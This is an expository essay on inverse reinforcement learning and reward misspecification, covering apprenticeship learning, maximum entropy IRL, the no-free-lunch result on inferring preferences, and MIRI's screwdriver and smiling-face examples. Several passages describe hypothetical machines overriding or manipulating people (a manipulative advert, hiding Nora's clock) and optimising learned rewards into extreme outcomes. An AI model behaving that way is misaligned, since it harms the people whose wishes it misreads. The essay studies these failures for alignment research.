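The time spent in each lane matched less closely in some cases. The nasty demonstrator spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32 per cent. Nobody had written down a true reward, so there was none to compare with.

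Abbeel and Ng note that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, though these "generally make intuitive sense". In the last row, however, the learned reward puts a small positive weight on hitting other cars, although the demonstrator was indifferent to them and hit them only because they were in the middle lane. The learner still collided about as often as the demonstrator. But on a road with two middle lanes, one empty and one full of traffic, a driver maximising this reward would choose the full one, other things being equal.

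### Maximum entropy

Matching a demonstrator's totals does not determine how a learner reaches them. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes a driver who covers 136 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month of ordinary trips. A model could match both numbers by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, on which it drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

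The same team's answer, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, was to choose the most evenly spread set of probabilities over routes that still matches the demonstrated totals. Entropy measures this spread. The resulting model favours a route only as far as the totals require, which makes the month with one absurd trip very unlikely. It has a simple form. If f_ζ is the list of feature totals along a trajectory ζ (zeta), then

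P(ζ) = exp(w·f_ζ) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

The model therefore uses a driver's lapses to estimate how strongly they prefer one route to another. If a driver takes one of two routes on three evenings in four, the best-fitting gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. With a gap of only 0.1, the driver would take the better route on 52 or 53 evenings in a hundred. If the driver always takes the same route, the choices aren't enough to determine how strong the preference is. The fit keeps improving as the gap grows, so something else has to limit the weights.

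To fit w, the learner maximises the probability of the recorded trajectories. The logarithm of that probability, for one trajectory, is w·f_ζ − log Z(w). Raising the weight on a feature increases the first term at a rate equal to the demonstrated total of that feature, and increases log Z(w) at a rate equal to the total the model expects. The gradient is the difference:

gradient = demonstrated feature totals − expected feature totals

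If the recorded trips average 3.3 miles of highway and the current model expects 5, the gradient for highway miles is −1.7, and the learner lowers that weight. The gradient reaches zero when the model's expected totals match the recorded averages, so the finished model also has Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. Training produces a single set of probabilities, so there is no need to choose among several policies or mix them.

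The formula suits road networks, where a turn leads where the driver expects. When outcomes depend on chance, spreading probability over whole trajectories creates a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky results, as Gleave and Toyer explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

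### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving over 12 weeks, which the team split into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too circular, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The team described each route using 22 features, which measured the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind.

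Given the start and end of a test trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. For 53.0 per cent of trips, the two routes matched over at least 90 per cent of the distance. Choosing the fastest route by estimated travel time scored 72.4 and 43.1 per cent on the same two measures. The best of the other models that learned from the drivers, which assigns probabilities turn by turn, scored 77.7 and 50.8 per cent. In the companion paper, the maximum entropy model's scores rose to 82.6 and 61.0 per cent with more training data and extra features for the time of day, traffic reports and individual road segments.

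In this model, the most likely route is also the one with the highest learned reward, so the test did involve maximising that reward, and the results were sensible. The task left little room for strange results, because every trip had a fixed destination and every road reduced the total reward, so prolonging the journey could not increase it.

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used the same protection in a much larger project. They also recommended the route with the highest learned reward, but they constrained the model so that no road could have a positive reward. Without such a constraint, a route could gain unlimited reward by repeating a loop whose total reward was positive. They found that a reward learned in one region predicted routes less well in others.

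### Matching and maximising in a faster car

This example separates the two uses of a learned reward. A car on a straight test road can hold 60, 90 or 110 km/h. The reward depends on two features. The first is speed, as a fraction of 200 km/h, and the second is blind driving, the share of time the car could not stop within the distance its driver can see. Blind driving is zero at all three speeds on this road. The demonstrator's true weights are 0.3 for speed and −0.7 for blind driving, so she drives at 110 km/h. Because conditions never change, we can use feature averages instead of discounted totals. Her averages are 0.55 for speed and 0 for blind driving.

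Suppose the algorithm's first policy is to hold 60, with averages of 0.3 for speed and 0 for blind driving. The demonstrator differs from it only in speed, so the weights that best separate them are 1 for speed and 0 for blind driving. The best policy under those weights is to drive at 110, which matches the demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops. The learner's driving is perfect by the demonstrator's standards, but the learned reward contains nothing about danger, because no policy on the test road was dangerous.

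The learner now drives a car that can reach 200 km/h on a winding road, where the value for blind driving is still 0 at 110 km/h but 0.9 at 200 km/h.

| Speed | Learned reward | Demonstrator's true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 110 km/h | 0.55 | 0.165 |
| 200 km/h | 1.00 | −0.33 |

Given the same demonstration, a machine that maximises the learned reward drives at 200, while one that aims to match the demonstrator's averages, 0.55 and 0, drives at 110 and earns the same reward as she did. The guarantee limits the loss of any policy whose averages are close to the demonstrator's. The maximiser's averages, 1.0 and 0.9, are about 1.0 away from hers, and at that distance the guarantee would allow a loss larger than any that occurs here.

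A simple check would show that this reward is flawed before anyone drove with it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Of nine hand-written rewards from published research, seven gave the trip with the crash the higher total. The learned reward in the example does too, because a parked car earns nothing for speed.

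The last set of weights can be a poor goal even in the original environment. In the projection method, each new w is the difference between the demonstrator's totals and the best match so far. As the match improves, the difference shrinks, and its direction depends on the small errors that remain. The last w is useful for correcting an existing collection of policies, but a new learner that maximised only this w would pursue the final correction without the earlier ones.

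When the learner can't match the demonstrator, the weights may settle on an incidental difference between the two. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the machine cannot learn to, so the learned rule becomes "if it collects a star, it's a human". A machine that trains on this rule may keep trying to collect stars and finish with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human. Christiano suggests that the player inspect the rule, stop collecting stars and let the machine learn again.

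Experiments with modern methods have produced a similar failure. These methods save computation by improving the policy only slightly each time the reward changes, whereas Abbeel and Ng solved for a new policy in every round. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) took the final reward from such a method and trained a fresh policy on it in the same simulated environment as the demonstrations. The simulated ant ended with a negative score on the true reward, and other simulated robots stopped improving well short of the demonstrator's performance. Retraining worked much better when they averaged several learned rewards, kept examples of all past behaviour and occasionally restarted the learner while the reward was still being fitted.

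A reward learned from two demonstrators in different environments may still be unsafe to maximise in a third. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, unless the environments meet a certain condition, some rewards consistent with both demonstrators lead to a suboptimal policy in the third environment.

Matching has a drawback in a new environment. If the winding road ices over and 110 becomes dangerous, the demonstrator would slow down, but the learner would still try to match her recorded averages, a speed of 0.55 and no blind driving. It can no longer achieve both, and the distance to her averages doesn't indicate which matters more, as a correct reward would. A main reason for learning rewards was the hope of adapting to changed conditions, which depends on maximising them.

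### What matching leaves out

Matching the demonstrator's averages constrains the learner only on the features the programmer lists. If the programmer in the example had listed speed but forgotten blind driving, a learner that spent half its time at 200 km/h and half at 20 km/h would average 110 km/h and match the demonstrator exactly. With blind driving on the list, the learner's average of at least 0.45 on that feature would not have matched the demonstrator's.

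Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward that includes progress towards the destination but leaves out the passengers' experience. A car that maximises it may accelerate and brake violently, because the reward does not penalise this. Matching the demonstrator's progress would not prevent it either. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features cannot express the true reward, their guarantee allows an extra loss proportional to the largest reward error in any state. This loss is small if the missing feature is a slight preference about lanes, but enormous if it is whether the car has hit a pedestrian.

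Matching also keeps the learner from doing much better than the demonstrator. The inequality limits the difference in both directions, so a learner within ε of the demonstrator's totals can do better by at most ε. Christiano adds that the method will copy every quirk that the features can measure. Syed and Schapire tested this on a similar highway in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, three years after Abbeel and Ng's paper, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast without caring about collisions and had 1.1 per second. Another drove slowly, tried to crash, and had 2.23 per second. Abbeel and Ng's projection method reproduced both collision rates exactly.

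Syed and Schapire's own method can do better because the programmer also tells it whether each feature is good or bad. Other things being equal, speed is good and collisions are bad, but the learner isn't told how much each matters. It looks for the policy with the greatest advantage over the demonstrator under the least favourable weights that fit these assumptions. A policy at least as good on every feature cannot be worse overall, whatever the true weights are. After watching the fast driver, the learner drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. After watching the bad driver, it drove at medium speed and hit nothing. It did the same with no demonstrator, so the programmer's labels alone were enough to produce safe driving here.

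## When the demonstrator makes mistakes

The drivers in the highway experiments did what they meant to do, even when they drove badly. People often fail to do what they mean to, because they forget things, misjudge distances or give in to temptations they had resolved to resist. With enough recordings, an occasional slip averages out, but a mistake that someone makes every time looks just like a preference.

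In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved that even unlimited observation would not solve this problem. Their observer knows what the demonstrator would do in every situation, including those that never arise, and how the environment responds to each action. This observer still cannot work out what the demonstrator wants without making assumptions about how the demonstrator turns wants into actions.

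### One policy, several explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong call the link between wants and actions a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so p(R) = π. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for the reward, while a person's planner includes their biases, habits and memory lapses. The observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

Suppose Nora sets an alarm for seven every evening, and every morning she turns it off and sleeps until nine. Her policy covers two states, evening and morning, with two actions in each. Her friends would say that she wants to get up at seven and is bad at it. Three other explanations fit her behaviour equally well:

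| Planner | Reward for what she does | Reward for the alternative | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Sets the alarm and sleeps in, whatever the rewards are |

If Nora is rational, she likes setting alarms and likes sleeping through the morning. If she is anti-rational, she dislikes both and reliably does what she likes least. If she is indifferent, she wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.

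All these explanations correctly predict what she does every evening and every morning, but they imply different actions for a machine built to help her. If it assumes she is rational, it sets the alarm and lets her sleep. If it assumes she is anti-rational, it leaves the alarm off and gets her out of bed. If it assumes her reward is zero, it has no reason to choose one action over another. Only a machine that assumes her friends are right sets the alarm and then makes sure she gets up.

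Mindermann and Armstrong proved the general result that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return the same policy whatever reward it receives. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, a name for results showing that a method can't guarantee anything without making assumptions.

They also show how much reward a machine can lose because of this ignorance. Regret is the difference between the reward a machine could have achieved and the reward it did achieve. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Take Nora's morning on its own, with rewards between −1 and 1. A machine that always gets her up might achieve −1 when 1 was available, a regret of 2, and so might a machine that always lets her sleep. A machine that tosses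 a coin averages 0 in both cases, a regret of 1. No machine can guarantee a lower regret, because any policy that does well under R does badly under −R, and Nora's behaviour rules out neither.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and it seems reasonable to hope that this preference would rule out the theory that Nora is anti-rational. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward.

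Any such program can also produce Nora's policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three odd explanations are barely longer than this minimum. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with a few lines of code. For the rational planner, the code takes the policy program, gives a reward of 1 to any action that matches it and 0 to any other, and adds an instruction to choose the highest reward. The anti-rational planner needs only some sign changes. The indifferent planner is the policy program itself, with a reward of zero.

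If we reverse both the reward and the planner in her friends' explanation, we get another explanation of the same behaviour, in which Nora wants to sleep in but chooses as though she wanted the opposite. Minus signs take up almost no space in a program, so we cannot tell a reward from its exact opposite by preferring short programs.

Mindermann and Armstrong further conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the odd ones, because a complete account of someone's planner has to include how strongly each bias acts in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, so a verdict on someone's rationality seems to contain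 information that isn't in the behaviour. The main result doesn't depend on these qualitative arguments, because even if the sensible explanation turned out to be short, it would only tie with the others.

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character, but they would have to know that explanation first.

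### Doing better than the demonstrator

A machine that only has to imitate Nora can ignore all this, because every explanation predicts the same behaviour. Paul Christiano has pointed out that a machine meant to do better than its demonstrator needs a model of the demonstrator's mistakes. To get Nora up at seven, the machine must treat the alarm as evidence of what she wants and the lie-in as a mistake. But it could equally treat the alarm as an overoptimistic mistake that she would be happier without, and leave her asleep. More accurate predictions wouldn't help it decide, because both explanations already predict her behaviour perfectly.

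A model of mistakes also gives the machine a reason to overrule people. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can replace a person's policy with one it chooses. If the person is not fully rational, the machine expects to achieve more of the person's reward by taking over than by leaving them alone. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's reward as putting them in a situation where their behaviour achieves little of that reward. A mild case would be a system that shows someone a manipulative advert and concludes from the purchase that they like the product. However, this definition can identify manipulation only if the observer already knows the person's actual reward. An observer who assumes that all buyers are rational would conclude that the advert helped the person get what they wanted.

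### Changes to the reward that leave no trace

Even if we know the planner, many rewards can still fit an optimal demonstrator, as Ng and Russell's degeneracy shows. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which rewards fit, for both optimal and noisy demonstrators, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′, so two routes to the same state can give different rewards.

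One change that leaves behaviour the same is potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a long run, each gain on entering a state cancels the later loss on leaving it, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. This changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

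In the commuting example, where γ is 0.9, suppose we give the lane a potential of 100 and every other state a potential of 0. The driver gains 90 on entering the lane and loses 100 on leaving it one step later, which is discounted to 90 at the time of the decision. The new reward appears to describe someone who loves entering the lane and hates leaving it, but the driver still takes the main road.

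The other change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the average the same. The main road has a two-in-ten chance of a jam. Adding 4 to the reward for running into the jam and subtracting 1 from the reward for getting straight home changes the average by 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, so we couldn't tell the original and changed rewards apart from any record of the driver's choices under those odds.

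Skalse and colleagues prove that, for the standard models of a noisy demonstrator, these two changes to the reward, alone or combined, are the only ones that leave the policy the same. If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, more changes leave the policy the same, because it depends only on which actions are best.

This ambiguity is harmless while the environment and the discount factor stay the same and the machine only has to find the best policy, because all the remaining rewards lead to the same one. But during the roadworks, when the chance of a jam is five in ten, the redistributed reward adds 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 to the main road's value. That raises it from 5.75 to 7.25, above the lane's 7, so the machine takes the main road when the driver would take the lane.

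### How far the model can be wrong

In practice, nobody knows a person's planner exactly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate work out how far a demonstrator can depart from the learner's model before the learned reward goes wrong. One common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the demonstrator takes every action sometimes but takes better ones more often:

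P(a in state s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(β·Q(s, b)) over all actions b

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. The demonstrator chooses almost at random when β is near 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is large.

If the aim is only to find the best policy, the demonstrator's mistakes don't have to follow this model's formula. Skalse and Abate prove that the model yields a reward with the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often in every state. A driver who takes the worse road one evening in three, for whatever reason, meets these conditions, but Nora doesn't, because on most mornings she takes what her friends consider the worse action.

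Ranking all policies correctly is much harder than finding the best one. For ranking, the Boltzmann model is robust to a wrong value of β but to no other error. A model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any departure from that assumption, even if the aim is only to find the best policy.

The learner also needs the right discount factor. Suppose the driver's is really 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9 and happens to choose the reward with a potential of 100 on the lane. At 0.9, this reward fits the driver's behaviour. At 0.89, entering the lane still gains 90, but the later loss on leaving it is discounted to 89. This gives the lane a spurious advantage of 1, which outweighs the main road's real advantage of less than a tenth of a point, so the learned reward favours the wrong road under the driver's own discount factor.

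Skalse and Abate prove that their result about slight changes in the discount factor or the transition probabilities also holds for slight errors about either. Even a tiny error can leave the learned reward almost unrelated to the true one, at a distance of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 means that they are opposites.

These are worst cases. A learner that prefers small rewards would not choose a potential of 100. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards can also remove some of the ambiguity. For instance, if only one kind of step can earn a reward, no two candidates differ by potential shaping. Such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, in which a wrong model of the demonstrator led to large errors in the learned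 reward but a better model reduced them.

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans drew attention in 2017 to more ordinary errors, about a person's options, information and planning horizon. It is easy to think of examples:

- A nurse drives to work every day although a bus passes her door. An observer who doesn't know that the last bus leaves before her shift ends will conclude that she dislikes buses.
- A man walks across town to a café that closed last week. If the observer assumes he knew about the closure, it looks as though he enjoys the walk, or locked doors.
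- A student spends her evenings on accountancy exams for the sake of a job she hopes to have in five years. An observer who looks only a few months ahead will conclude that she likes the exams.

The observer has assumed the wrong decision problem for these people, who have made no mistake in reasoning. Assuming their choices are noisier would not correct the observer's error, because each of them would do the same thing every time.

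### Adding assumptions about people

People constantly infer each other's wishes and often agree about them, although the no-free-lunch theorem applies to people too. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as wanting something and as acting rationally.

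Armstrong and Mindermann's example is a contestant in a spelling bee who gives a wrong letter, swears, calls themselves an idiot and turns red. If we assume that shame and regret are evidence about a person's reward, we can conclude that the wrong letter was a mistake. The same assumption would help us interpret Nora's behaviour if she wakes at nine, groans and phones her manager to apologise. One such assumption can settle many cases. Once it is in place, simplicity becomes useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that most episodes of shame mean much the same thing than to interpret each one separately.

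But the machine must treat shame as evidence, not as something to minimise. Otherwise it could score well by hiding the clock from Nora. The assumption is also a judgement about what matters. Mindermann and Armstrong compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. An observer who already accepts some values can infer others from behaviour, but cannot infer the first ones from behaviour alone.

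Researchers have made this approach work on a small scale. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a study by Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who simulated people choosing between vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and a chain of doughnut stores. Some people were noisily rational, some could be led astray by a nearby doughnut store and foresaw this, and some could be led astray but didn't foresee it. Each of these three types either knew which places were open or wasn't sure, which made six planners. The program inferred planners and preferences jointly, with decent success.

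Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to the short list of planners, which included no anti-rational ones. Even so, the evidence sometimes left two explanations open, such as that a person's choices were very noisy or that they had failed to foresee the temptation. Learning the planner from data is harder than listing the possibilities. Skalse and Abate report that when Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, they met significant practical difficulties.

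### More tasks, more kinds of evidence, or more caution

Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh (2017) combined a person's behaviour across many tasks, which Skalse and colleagues cite as a way to reduce ambiguity. The driver's switch to the lane during the roadworks narrowed the range of possible gaps earlier. It also rules out the redistributed reward, which predicted that the driver would take the main road. If the demonstrator acts optimally, observing them in a wide enough range of environments leaves only harmless differences between the possible rewards, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

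This doesn't work for Nora unless we also know something about her planner. We could watch her on holiday, in hotels and with a louder alarm, but the rational explanation would assign a reward of 1 to whatever she did there, and the indifferent explanation would add it to her routine. Mindermann and Armstrong's observer already knows what she would do in all these places and still can't tell which explanation is right.

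An observer can also ask people to compare outcomes. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of short stretches of behaviour can determine the reward of every possible step if people's errors follow a Boltzmann formula. The errors help, as the drivers' lapses do in the maximum entropy model, because error-free comparisons would reveal only which option is better, not by how much. This method again relies on a correct model of how people make mistakes.

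*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss when several rewards remain possible. Suppose Nora may want either to get up or to sleep in, and the machine can wake her, leave her alone or open the curtains.

| Action | Reward if she wants to get up | Reward if she wants to sleep in | Largest loss |
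|---|---|---|---|
| Wake her | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Leave her alone | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Open the curtains | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The loss is how much worse an action scores than the best action under the same reward. A machine that picked one of the two rewards arbitrarily could lose 2, while one that opens the curtains never loses more than 0.8. Lazzati and Metelli use this remaining loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the task. If the loss is too large, they recommend collecting more evidence or, if there is none, accepting a weaker guarantee.

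Their method needs a limited set of candidate reward functions. If every reward between −1 and 1 is possible, opening the curtains might be the worst thing the machine could do, and Mindermann and Armstrong's bound applies again. Someone must therefore make enough assumptions about Nora to rule out most of the possibilities before the machine can be cautious about what she wants.

### A wrong reward and a bad maximum

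Suppose Nora tells the machine that she wants to be up at seven and that sleeping in is a mistake. The machine then fits a reward equal to the number of minutes she spends out of bed between midnight and nine. This reward ranks the mornings on record as she does, with getting up at seven better than eight and eight better than nine, but it is highest if she never goes to bed.

A better model of her mistakes would not prevent this, because the machine's model of them is already correct. In the earlier examples, the candidate rewards disagreed about what to do on an ordinary morning, and her behaviour was consistent with all of them. Here the learned reward is right about ordinary mornings, and problems arise when the machine searches for the best possible one.

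## The screwdriver example: why a simple learned boundary has extreme best cases

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the same kind of failure in a machine that makes screwdrivers. The machine learns to tell screwdrivers from other objects using detailed 3D scans of 10,000 of each, without being given a definition of a screwdriver, and then makes whatever scores highest. Its operators want fairly average screwdrivers, but they may get extremely tiny ones, which are cheaper and easier to produce.

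Taylor and colleagues spend two sentences on inverse reinforcement learning as one way to teach the machine. They write that the learner would "by default learn a simple separation of the concepts", and that maximising the resulting reward would probably lead to edge cases. An edge case is an outcome that scores very high on the learned reward but is unlike the examples in ways that matter.

They offer no proof or experiment for this, but it fits Ng and Russell's programme and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which both put weight on whatever distinguishes the demonstrator. That is why blind driving got no weight on the test road. Similarly, if all 20,000 scanned objects are between 10 and 30 cm long, length may not help separate screwdrivers from the rest, so the simplest rule leaves it out.

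Classifiers do find such shortcuts. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that learned to identify bugs on microscope slides very accurately. The staff had prepared the slides for each kind of bug on a different day, and the classifier was telling the kinds apart by the size of the air bubbles.

### Hibbard's smiling faces

The argument predates the screwdriver example. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that such a machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

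Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do and would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) answers that telling two things apart is different from putting them in different categories. Any program can tell a photograph of a face from a picture of a molecular smiley, because the pixels differ. Whether it counts both as smiles depends on the concept it has learned, and the training photographs may not determine which concept it learns.

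He supports this with a count. A 256 × 256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Every way of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept. Each labelled photograph only halves the number of concepts that remain, so any realistic training set leaves an enormous number. Which one the program learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some concepts over others. If the training set contains no molecular smileys, the photographs fit a concept that includes them just as well as one that excludes them.

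Hibbard's reply has some merit, because a recogniser trained on enough dolls, drawings and statues could learn to reject them. But Yudkowsky argues that even a perfect recogniser of human smiles would not fix the proposal. A sufficiently powerful machine could wire real faces into a permanent smile and make copies of them. The recogniser would classify every face correctly, but the goal still wouldn't include whether anyone was happy.

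Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, explains the failure by plotting possible outcomes on three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Almost all human experience lies in a small region where these objects are about two metres tall and matter morally. Hibbard's goal rewards only the number. The largest numbers require very small objects, and the smallest things that can imitate a smile have little moral worth.

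Soares compares this with linear programming, the method Ng and Russell used, where the best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region or along an edge that includes a corner. He argues that the best solutions to other goals also tend to lie on a boundary, for "intuitively similar reasons", but this is an analogy, not a theorem. Hibbard acknowledged the flaw in his proposal in 2012.

### Variables left out of the score

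Both MIRI papers quote a 2014 remark by Stuart Russell. When a system optimises a function of many variables but the objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

To see how this happens, imagine that the screwdriver rule depends only on the shape of the tip. The machine has 10 kg of steel and earns a point for each object the rule accepts. A 20 cm screwdriver weighs 100 g. If the proportions stay the same, weight varies with the cube of length, so the machine can make

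number of screwdrivers = 100 × (20 / length in cm)³

| Length | Weight of each | Number from 10 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 337.5 g | 29 |
| 20 cm | 100 g | 100 |
| 10 cm | 12.5 g | 800 |
| 1 cm | 12.5 mg | 800,000 |
| 2 mm | 0.1 mg | 100 million |

The score doesn't include length directly, but shorter screwdrivers use less steel, so the best plan is to make them as small as the machine's tools allow. If the tools couldn't make anything shorter than 20 cm, the same machine would make 100 normal screwdrivers, with no sign that its goal was wrong.

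Which extreme is best depends on what the machine is rewarded for. If that is the turning force a single tool can withstand, the best plan may be one screwdriver that weighs 10 kg and is about 93 cm long. In a talk published by MIRI as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor pointed out that extremely small, extremely large and toxic sandwiches all technically count as sandwiches.

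Some omitted variables are harmless. If every handle colour costs the same, colour doesn't affect how many screwdrivers the machine can make, so maximising that number doesn't push colour to an extreme. Russell allows for this by saying that omitted variables are "often" set to extreme values. An omitted variable causes trouble when people care about it and the machine can increase its reward by making it worse.

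The relevant variable may also be one nobody has thought of. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator on an abstract model of a circuit board, but on the real board it produced a circuit that used the printed tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

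### Scores that keep rising

The second mechanism can produce a strange result even when the machine makes only one object and the rule omits nothing. Let x be a feature that distinguishes screwdrivers from other objects, and suppose the two groups are equally common. In each group, x follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on +2 for screwdrivers and −2 for other objects.

The best possible classifier compares how probable each value of x is in the two groups. The logarithm of this ratio, called the log-odds, is

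[(x + 2)² − (x − 2)²] / 2 = 8x / 2 = 4x

At x = 2, where the average screwdriver is, the log-odds are 8, so the odds that the object is a screwdriver are about 3,000 to 1. At x = 4 they are about 9 million to 1, and at x = 10 they exceed 10^17 to 1. The log-odds rise without limit as x increases, although the highest x among 10,000 screwdrivers would usually be only about 5.9. A machine told to make the object with the highest odds of being a screwdriver would make x as large as it could.

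More training data would not help, because 4x is already exactly right for the classifier's task of judging which of the two groups an object came from. An object at 10 is 8 standard deviations from the average screwdriver and 12 from the average other object, so the first group is a much better guess. But an object the machine builds at 10 comes from neither group, so even a perfect classifier's score can be a bad thing to maximise.

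This depends on how the two groups are distributed. If the other objects are more varied, with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the log-odds peak at x = 3.3 and then fall. With a standard deviation of 10, they peak at 2.04, very close to the average screwdriver. A wide enough range of negative examples therefore moves the maximum close to a typical screwdriver.

Such a range is hard to assemble for real objects, which vary in thousands of ways. As Taylor and colleagues point out, the negative examples that matter are the edge cases an optimiser might find, and few of these are in the training set. People can label some strange objects and add them, but these may be hard to judge, and the retrained classifier will usually have other edge cases. Researchers have tested this extensively on image classifiers.

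A generative adversarial network, or GAN, finds new negative examples automatically. A program called the generator makes objects, and another called the discriminator learns to tell them from the real examples. If the generator starts at −2, the discriminator's best score is 4x, which pushes the generator upwards. If it overshoots to 10, its new objects become the negative examples, and the best score changes to 48 − 8x, which pushes it back down. Once its objects match the real examples, the score is zero everywhere. The method works because the discriminator keeps learning. Someone who saved the first discriminator and maximised its score would be maximising 4x again.

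Taylor and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for complex tasks, because a machine may be much better at detecting differences than at removing them. If the generator can't obtain the original screwdrivers' exact paint colours, the discriminator can always identify its products by colour. The generator then gets little credit for improving anything else, like Christiano's video-game player that kept trying to collect stars.

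### Why patches are said to fail

Yudkowsky uses the term "edge instantiation" for the general hypothesis that most goals we might formalise or teach have their maximum at an extreme that people would find weird. If the hypothesis is right, simple repairs will usually move the maximum to another weird extreme.

Each rule the operators add blocks one route, but the machine still searches for the highest count. In the steel example, the operators find 100 million tiny screwdrivers and add a rule that each must be 20 cm long. The machine can still make them thinner. At a tenth of the usual thickness, each screwdriver uses a hundredth of the steel, so the machine makes 10,000 screwdrivers that bend when first used. If the operators then specify the thickness, it can make the shafts hollow. Soares describes similar repairs to Hibbard's proposal. If the operators forbid robots that imitate happiness,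 the machine may drug people, and if they forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly.

Another repair, called satisficing, is to ask for enough instead of as much as possible. Suppose the machine gets 1 point if it delivers at least 100 working screwdrivers and nothing otherwise, and that one screwdriver in a thousand is faulty. If it makes them 20 cm long, it has steel for exactly 100, and the chance that all of them work is about 90 per cent. At 19 cm it can make 116, and the chance of getting fewer than 100 working ones falls below one in 10^30. Making them 2 mm long would reduce that chance even further, so a machine that strictly maximises its probability of success would still choose 2 mm.

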